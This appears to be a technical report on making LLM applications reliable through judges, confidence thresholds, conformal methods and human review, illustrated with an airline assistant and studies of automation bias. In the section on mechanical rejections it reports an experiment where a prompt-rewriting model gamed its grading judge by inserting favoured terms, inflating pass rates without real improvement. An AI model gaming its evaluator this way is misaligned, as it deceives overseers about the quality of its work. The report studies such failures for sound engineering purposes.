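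Both rates need to be measured again whenever the model that writes the answers changes. Iyengar found that, with 16 of 19 trained scorers, wrong answers from a stronger model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a weaker one. The effect disappeared when the threshold was reset for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A judge that outputs only yes or no can't be adjusted this way because it has no threshold.

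### The ceiling on sampling many answers

A judge can also choose among several answers to the same request. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The judge then accepts a sampled answer with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), where the first term is the probability that the answer is right and accepted, and the second is the probability that it is wrong and accepted.

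If the system draws N answers and delivers one of the accepted ones at random, two things must happen for it to succeed. The judge must accept at least one answer, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the delivered answer must be right, which has probability tp/s. Therefore

success = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Drawing more answers brings the second factor closer to 1 but leaves the first unchanged, so success on a task can never exceed tp/(tp + f(1 − p)). Iyengar proves this limit and a more general formula for mixing several models. The proof assumes that the answers to a given task are independent.

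The effect of adding a judge depends heavily on how hard the task is. For example, a judge might accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while the model it checks is right 90% of the time on an easy task and 5% of the time on a hard one.

| Task and number of samples | At least one sample right | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
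| Easy, 1 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Easy, 10 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Hard, 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| Hard, 10 | 40.1% | 18.7% | 74.7% | 6.6% |
| Hard, 100 | 99.4% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |

A few extra samples replace most refusals with right answers on the easy task, but on the hard task they mostly replace refusals with wrong answers. Raising the ceiling on the hard task to 99% would require a judge that accepts only about 1 wrong answer in 2,000.

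The ceiling has to be worked out for each kind of task and then averaged. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the average ceiling is 59%. Putting the average accuracy of 47.5% into the formula gives 81%, which is far too high.

Researchers first saw the effect as a gap between how often a model produces a right answer and how often the system selects it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a trained scorer chose the final answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

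In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used test suites to check generated programs and traced the limit of resampling to wrong programs that passed. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they generated. When each wrong program delivered carried a penalty, the best number of samples was often below 10, even if computing was free. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best number could be zero, meaning that the system should not attempt the task.

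Iyengar turned these observations into a planning method. It estimates p, t and f from a small set of labelled tasks, then uses the formula to choose the models, the number of samples and the number of judge calls. On new tasks, the best version came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting tested. Fixed rules such as "always use the strongest model" each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

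Iyengar's method counts a withheld answer as a failure, so a judge can lower the score when there is only one answer to assess. On a set of software issues, filtering single patches lowered the share resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there were no other patches to use instead. An airline that can pass rejected answers to its staff would evaluate the filter by how many wrong answers it stopped.

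If the system always delivers the highest-scoring answer, the formula changes, and the ceiling becomes the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. On MATH-500, this method reached 86–93%, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. Because the results vary by benchmark, a builder has to test both methods.

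### When more judges lower precision

A majority vote among judges makes the final verdict more likely to be the one most judges would give. This improves accuracy on answers that most judges assess correctly and reduces it on answers that most of them misjudge.

In one of Iyengar's examples, a model is right 40% of the time. Judges always accept 90% of the right answers and always reject the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and each judge call accepts these with probability 75%. It accepts the other 40% with probability 5%, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers overall. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all the convincing wrong answers and none of the others, so it accepts 60% of wrong answers and still 90% of right ones. The ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, falls from 56% to 50%.

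In general, the ceiling depends on p and on the ratio f/t. Adding judges lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. In the pooled MATH-500 results, moving from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. This happened because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

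The extra calls changed the success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so they mainly wasted money. On GPQA, however, they added 4.8 points with 64 samples. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may accept fewer wrong answers, but the condition under which a vote helps applies to any judges.

Asking the checking model different questions may work better than repeating the same one. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls to one model, using eight prompts aimed at different faults, and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight of the calls. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

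### Why a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval

In Wahi's system, models propose and grade changes to prompts, but no model can approve a change that a fixed software rule has rejected. The grading model can still reject a change that passes every rule. An LLM application built the same way would deliver an answer only if every exact validator and the judge accepted it.

One reason is that the exact check uses better evidence on the point it tests. If the booking database lists a refund of €104 and the answer gives €140, a judge's approval of the explanation does not make €140 more likely to be right.

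The rule also limits what a system can gain by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In one of Wahi's experiments, a model rewriting prompts learned to put terms the judge favoured into every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system got no better at identifying defects. An application that retries until the judge accepts its output creates a milder form of the same pressure.

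Over roughly fifty rounds of changes, Wahi's software rejected or reversed 13. It reversed six of these after the measured pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi did not run the system without these checks, so the count does not show how many harmful changes the grading model would have stopped on its own.

The main objection to fixed rules is that they also reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most of which differed from the expected answer in language, format or notation. TinyV therefore uses a small model to recheck each rejection. This improved training results by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts. For a refund, it is safer to correct the rule so that "€104" and "104.00" count as the same amount, and to send any remaining disputes to a person.

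## Choosing when the system declines or hands over

An answer that has passed every check can still be doubtful. The system can deliver it, decline to answer, or hand the request to a person. In selective answering, the system gives each answer a confidence score and delivers only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among delivered answers, but the system also delivers fewer of them, so the builder has to decide how many answers to give up for fewer errors.

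### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose the airline's assistant receives 100,000 requests in 50 days, and 1 answer in 500 still contains a costly error after the exact checks. Each error that reaches a customer costs the airline €1,000. Staff review costs €2 per answer, and each refusal costs €5 because the customer then phones. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that reviewers correct every error.

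| Threshold | Answer rate | Costly errors delivered | Residual error rate | Total cost if staff review the rest | Total cost if the system refuses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 1 in 500 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 50 | 95% | 150 | 1 in 633 | €160,000 | €175,000 |
| 70 | 85% | 110 | 1 in 773 | €140,000 | €185,000 |
| 90 | 70% | 75 | 1 in 933 | €135,000 | €225,000 |
| 95 | 50% | 45 | 1 in 1,111 | €145,000 | €295,000 |

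The cheapest threshold is 90 if answers scoring below it go to review, and 50 if the system refuses to give them. Withholding an answer is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of withholding it divided by the cost of an error. That ratio is 1 in 500 for review and 1 in 200 for refusal. Of the 15,000 answers that score between 70 and 90, 35 are wrong, or 1 in 429, so they are worth reviewing but not worth refusing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this method of trading errors against rejections to Chow's work in 1970.

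The cheapest threshold does not meet the airline's limit of one such error a week, which allows about 7 in 100,000 requests. Even a threshold of 95 lets 45 errors through. Moving from 90 to 95 costs €40,000 in extra reviews and stops 30 errors, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth at least €1,333. To get down to 7, the airline needs better checks or a score that separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

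### Keeping the decision outside the model

Developers can also train a model to abstain, which counteracts the usual reward for guessing. One method, TruthRL, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied it to three small open-weight models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) and found the answer rate hard to control. They trained each model with three different rewards for abstaining, but the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

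Training the models only for accuracy and applying an external threshold afterwards gave more control. With a trained predictor as the confidence signal, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same answer rate, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The models answered factual questions from memory, so the result may not apply to retrieval or agents.

Any comparison of two models' accuracy has to use the same answer rate. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may look more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest about.

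### Comparing the confidence signals

A builder can choose among five kinds of signal:

- Stated confidence. The system asks the model how sure it is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model.
- Token probabilities. The software averages the probabilities that the model gave to the word fragments it wrote. Many commercial services hide these, but *Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes using a second model's probabilities for the same text.
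- Agreement between repeated answers. The system asks several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. This costs several runs and misses any error that the model makes every time. In *Proxy Confidence*, the signal became much less useful as a model's repeated answers grew more alike.
- A trained predictor. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the answer is right. It adds little cost per answer, but the builder needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong.
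- A check's score. This can come from a model judge or a much smaller model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that a small model trained to decide whether a text supports a claim matched or beat LLM scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computing. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures how improbable a second model finds the answer.

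The usual measure of a signal is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, 2026). A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, and the best internal signals reached 0.69 to 0.73.

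It is more useful for a builder to know how far the error rate falls when the system withholds its least confident answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) measured this using agreement between ten answers as the measure of confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) recorded the stated confidence of six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. The table uses the harder version of that test, in which irrelevant documents surround the evidence. The effect of a confidence threshold of 90 is calculated from the published counts.

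| Signal | Model or task | Answer rate | Error rate before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of 90 or more | Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 19% → 11% | Sánchez |
| Stated confidence of 90 or more | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 21% → 19% | Sánchez |
| Token probability | Qwen-8B, high-probability answers only | 80% | 26% → 21% | *The Alignment Paradox* |
| Second model's token probability | Agents on customer service tasks | 50% | 23% → 13% | *Proxy Confidence* |
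| Agreement between two answers | GPT-5 on SimpleQA | 56% | 47% → 25% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Agreement between ten answers | Qwen2.5-14B on trivia | 62% | 9% → 4% | Dong and Shinnou |

The tasks differ too much to rank the signals, but none of the thresholds cut the error rate by much more than half. The airline needs to cut its error rate nearly thirtyfold, so a threshold can provide only part of that reduction.

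Zhang and colleagues compared several signals on the same questions. When they withheld as many answers as TruthRL did, 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using agreement between repeated answers. The trained predictor gave the most consistent results overall. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own signals, but a predictor refitted to the new model performed almost as well as before. A builder who changes the model should therefore refit the predictor as well as reset the threshold.

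Stated confidence varies greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for nearly all its answers, so a threshold of 90 removed almost none of them. Across the six models in Sánchez's test, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. A provisional rescoring that corrected some of the automatic marking reduced that share to about half, but many confident errors remained.

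In a broader test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five models did worse than this guesser.

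A confidence signal can be poor overall and still work at the threshold for delivering an answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's highest confidence level was within one percentage point of its actual accuracy, while another level was off by about 50 points. If a builder delivers only answers at the highest level, the second error matters only because it may cause needless refusals.

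The evidence is less encouraging for agents. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

Accurate confidence in each step would not solve this, because the success of the whole run also depends on how often the errors coincide. If an agent is right 90% of the time on each of two steps, both steps succeed 90% of the time if the errors always coincide and 80% of the time if they never do. The builder therefore has to measure confidence against whether whole runs succeed, preferably just before the agent does something irreversible.

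### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past cases to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but a poor score makes the system withhold more. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to single claims within an answer. With 99 past requests and a 90% target, the procedure is:

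1. Build the calibration set. Split the model's answers to the 99 requests into single claims, and have people mark each claim right or wrong.
2. Score every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's best practical score counted how many of five further answers to the same request repeated the claim.
3. For each of the 99 answers, find the lowest threshold that removes all its wrong claims.
4. Sort these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and take the 90th. In general, with n answers and a tolerated failure rate α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
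5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and join the rest into a text.

Filtering guarantees that a new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no wrong claim, provided the new request comes from the same source as the other 99. This is because the threshold the new answer needs is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and the chosen threshold is high enough for 90 of them.

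This is an average over calibration sets and requests, and it leaves several things open:

- It does not apply to each answer or each topic. If eight in nine questions are about baggage, the airline could reach 90% overall with 95% on baggage and only 50% on refunds. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for subgroups.
- One calibration set can be unlucky. With 25 calibration answers, Mohri and Hashimoto found that the achieved rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.
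- It fails when the inputs change. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using GPT-4's claims and applied them to another model's, and the results could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also lowered reliability sharply. Adding such claims to the calibration set restored the target, but many more answers came out empty.
- It counts an empty answer as correct.

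Empty answers can account for most of the apparent reliability. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports results for GPT-4o-mini on two question sets:

| Question set and target | Answers with any content left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
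| TriviaQA, 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, the system answered almost no questions under the stricter target, and the answers it did give were not noticeably more reliable. 28% of them still contained unsupported claims. On TriviaQA, the filter improved the answers that users would receive. The exact percentages are uncertain because each set had only 60 questions and an LLM marked the claims.

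Mohri and Hashimoto's original results were more favourable because the targets were lower. On short biographies by GPT-4, they raised the share without errors from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Deleting claims can also make a correct answer misleading, for example by removing the seven-day exception from the refund rule for saver tickets. The usual guarantee assumes that joining the remaining claims changes nothing. One later method, coherent factuality, keeps a claim only together with the claims it depends on, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires the true dependencies, which may be unavailable. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by drawing whole answers whose claims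 score well. It reports more useful answers at the same target, especially when the claims depend on one another.

A builder who sets a maximum residual error rate needs a guarantee that covers only delivered answers, and Dong and Shinnou provide one. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the calibration answers the system would deliver and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. They then choose the threshold that delivers the most answers while keeping this confidence limit below the builder's maximum. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, again only for cases like those in the calibration set. The proof requires a stricter confidence limit when the builder tries several thresholds, but Dong and Shinnou did not apply this correction in their experiments.

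If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. For Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, this happened in 99 of 100 trials on TriviaQA with a 5% error target, the strictest tested. Strict targets also require a lot of data. Even if the airline tested only one threshold and found no errors, it would need about 300 delivered answers to show an error rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 42,000 to show one below 1 in 14,000.

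A system can also use a conformal threshold to decide when to ask the user a question. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that keeps every possible action scoring above a conformal threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. The airline's assistant could do the same when a message might be about changing or cancelling a flight. Asking "Do you want to change or cancel?" is much less of a burden than a refusal or a review.

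### Adapting reliance as evidence accumulates

A threshold set at launch will become too strict or too loose as the model, the documents and the customers change. Samani and Atkeson list six decisions that a system can revise as it learns how reliable the model is. Each requires something besides the model. The airline examples are illustrative.

| Decision | What the system needs | Example at the airline |
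|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the answer | Another source | Staff answer group-booking questions until the assistant does well on them in tests |
| How much weight the model's output gets | Other information to combine with it | A judge that has missed several errors counts for less in the combined score |
| When to ask the model | A way to continue without it | The website shows the standard fare rule without a written explanation |
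| Whether to check an output before using it | A check | Staff review all refund answers but only a sample of baggage answers |
| Whether an output already in use stays in use | A way to continue without it | The airline withdraws a saved reply after a complaint |
| Which options the model may choose from | A way to enforce the limits independently | The booking system lets the assistant change seats but not cancel tickets |

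A system can work well with fewer checks when it gets good feedback. Samani and Atkeson describe work by Kiyani and colleagues in which a Sudoku program adjusted its thresholds using feedback from a stronger verifier. The program checked fewer moves and was nearly as accurate as when it checked every move.

A system gets feedback only on the answers someone checks, so if staff see only low-confidence answers, nobody will notice when the confident ones get worse. Samani and Atkeson recommend also checking a random sample of the confident answers and weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of being selected. If staff review a random 1% of the delivered answers, each error they find represents about 100. Older results should count for less when the model may have changed without notice.

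Rare errors make this kind of learning slow. With a threshold of 90, the airline delivers 1,400 answers a day and would sample 14. At an error rate of 1 in 933, staff would find a costly error about once every 67 days, so the airline could send out dozens more such errors before noticing that the rate had doubled. For the worst errors, such as cancelling the wrong ticket, the airline still has to rely on software limits that no single model error can bypass.

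## Organising human review

A human reviewer is a check like any other, with a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate. The cost table for choosing a threshold assumed that staff correct every error they review, but reviewers do much worse in tests with planted errors.

### How many errors reviewers miss

The most direct test comes from primary care. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians could edit every draft before sending it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

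epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. In the other misses, they edited the draft but left the error in, so the share of drafts that staff edit is a poor measure of how many errors they catch.

Four planted errors are too few to estimate a general false acceptance rate, but they suggest that the earlier cost table is optimistic. The next table shows the costs if reviewers catch one error in three and the other assumptions stay the same.

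| Threshold | Answers reviewed | Total cost if staff catch every error | Total cost if staff catch one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | €160,000 | €193,000 |
| 70 | 15,000 | €140,000 | €200,000 |
| 90 | 30,000 | €135,000 | €218,000 |
| 95 | 50,000 | €145,000 | €248,000 |

With these reviewers, a threshold of 90 costs more than no review. They catch only a third of the errors, so reviewing an answer saves money only if its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 167, instead of 1 in 500.

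### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer at the airline could approve a draft that promises a refund the customer is not owed, or fail to notice that a draft leaves out the deadline.

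Training in AI does not seem to prevent reviewers from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group saw suggestions without errors, and the other saw suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

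Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone this requirement, so it applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

A citation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer of a retrieval system built on Llama-4 Scout, along with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the answer and could change their own answers.

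Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system, as 110 wrong answers were corrected and 23 right ones became wrong. Some of that gain may come from thinking about the question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without the system.

The danger lies in the 48 cases where a physician was right and the system was wrong:

| Physician's view of the system's sources | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
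|---|---|---|
| No source supports the system's answer | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| At least one source supports it | 8 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random, so the cases in the second row may also have been harder. But the result matters to anyone who relies on citations to make review safe. If the airline's software shows the wrong fare rule beside a draft that agrees with it, a reviewer may approve the draft more readily than if it showed no rule. So the reviewer needs a way to look up the booking independently.

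Reviewers also reject good advice. The physicians kept their own answer 36% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right. A builder who counts only the system errors that reviewers miss would overlook these cases.

Several other conditions affect both rates:

- How rare errors are. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that people may accept errors more readily when a model is usually right. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of their drafts. At the airline's rate of 1 in 500, someone who spends four minutes on each answer would meet a costly error about once in 33 hours, so a miss rate measured in such a study could be too optimistic.
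- How fluent the text is. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by an LLM made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors.
- How much time the reviewer has. *AI Consilium* also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A builder who counts on better decisions and faster work from the same review may get only one of them.

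### When a person improves on the model

Many trials test whether AI helps people, but a builder deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether the person and the model together do better than the model alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

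The result depended on who was better to begin with. Combinations beat both partners where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research group ran the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

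Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, general review becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks. At the airline, that might be a note from an earlier phone call.

Most of these experiments predate capable LLMs, but newer evidence is consistent with them. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that physicians and AI together were better than the AI alone.

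There is good reason to doubt pessimistic conclusions drawn from the older experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant did about 30 trials in one session and never found out when the AI had been wrong.

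Feedback seems to matter most when the AI explains its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate is uncertain and there may be no benefit. No experiment in the set varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, telling reviewers which errors they missed takes little effort, and the airline could start doing it without waiting for better evidence.

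### Invented citations in court filings and a KPMG report

Some published work shows what happens when review is required but not carried out in practice. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) that a publication by the consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. KPMG presumably has people review its reports before publishing them.

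Two Delaware cases suggest how such review fails. In one, reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, three lawyers were responsible for a brief that cited invented authorities. One of them accepted responsibility for the errors but said he had received the brief at the last minute. He had no time to check it, so having his name on it provided no extra review.

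In the other case, lawyers had to correct a brief after their opponents pointed out fabricated quotations. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that compares quotations with their sources would have missed these descriptions because they were no longer presented as quotations.

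These cases prove that professionals sometimes sign work that nobody has checked properly. They can't show how often, for several reasons:

- Nobody knows how many filings used AI, or how many of those a person reviewed, so there is nothing to divide the count by.
- Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Falsehoods that no court noticed are missing.
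- Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get.
- Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out. They often had no lawyer to review anything.

Even the trend is hard to read, because cases can take time to reach the database. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a decline that Charlotin largely credits to better models and tools. If these figures include all of the database's 2026 cases, about 940 cases date from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December. The counts for the latest quarters may therefore still rise. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

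### Working out the load

The builder can estimate in advance how much time proper review will take. In the earlier example, a check withholds 1,250 of 10,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. The airline receives 10,000 requests in five days, so it would need about two full-time reviewers. Reading all 10,000 answers would take 667 hours and about 17 people.

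The next table compares three arrangements. It assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and leave right answers alone.

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Wrong answers delivered if staff catch 1 in 3 | Wrong answers delivered if staff catch 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline whatever the check withholds | 0 | 200 of 8,750 (2.3%) | 200 of 8,750 (2.3%) |
| Review whatever the check withholds | 83 | 733 of 10,000 (7.3%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |
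| Review everything, with no check before it | 667 | 667 of 10,000 (6.7%) | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) |

Sending withheld answers to staff can more than triple the residual error rate compared with declining them, because reviewers release some wrong answers that the check had stopped. Reviewers could miss only about 1 in 28 of the wrong answers they see if the error rate is to stay at the 2.3% achieved by declining. Review also raises the answer rate, and the airline should weigh that benefit against the extra errors.

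When an answer is withheld, it may be better if staff never see the draft. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI drafts with real replies. C4TBH's *ai drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports their finding that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details and lacked useful follow-up questions.

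*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and finds inconsistent time savings. Clinicians in the pilots edited nearly every draft they used. The airline could time its own staff editing AI drafts and writing replies from scratch on a few hundred requests. If the two take about as long, writing from scratch has the advantage of removing the risk that a fluent but wrong draft will persuade the reviewer.

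### Comparing review designs

Reviewing every output makes sense when there are few documents and a single error would do serious harm, as with legal briefs. For an assistant that handles many requests, it is expensive, and reviewers see so few errors that their attention may slip. In Biro's study, physicians reviewed every draft and still missed most of the errors.

Reviewing a random 1% of the 8,750 delivered answers takes only about six hours. This measures the error rate but prevents almost no errors, because the other 99% were delivered without review.

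Routing sends only doubtful answers to people, so reviewers see more errors per hour but never see the errors in confident answers. Telling reviewers how doubtful each answer is may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors.

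One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and traffic light based on the average of three other models' assessments. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial introduced the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so they may not both have helped. Half of the recommendations were wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer at the airline would see.

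Seeding, which means mixing known errors into a reviewer's normal work, is the most practical way to measure the reviewer's false acceptance rate when real errors are rare. Someone who reads 120 answers a day, with costly errors in 1 in 500, sees a real one about every four days. If the airline plants an error in 1 answer in 50, the reviewer sees more than two planted errors a day and reaches 100 after about eight weeks. If the reviewer misses 20 of those 100, their true false acceptance rate is probably between 13% and 29%.

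The planted errors should come from the assistant's past mistakes, and the software must remove them before anything goes to a customer. Planting errors also allows immediate feedback to reviewers, which Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests may help. None of the trials described here tested whether planting errors improves review, so its value for measurement is clearer than its value for training.

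Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. However, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the system contradicted. The airline could go further by having the reviewer enter the ticket type and refund amount from the booking before the draft appears. Software would then compare these entries with the draft, so the reviewer could not overlook a difference.

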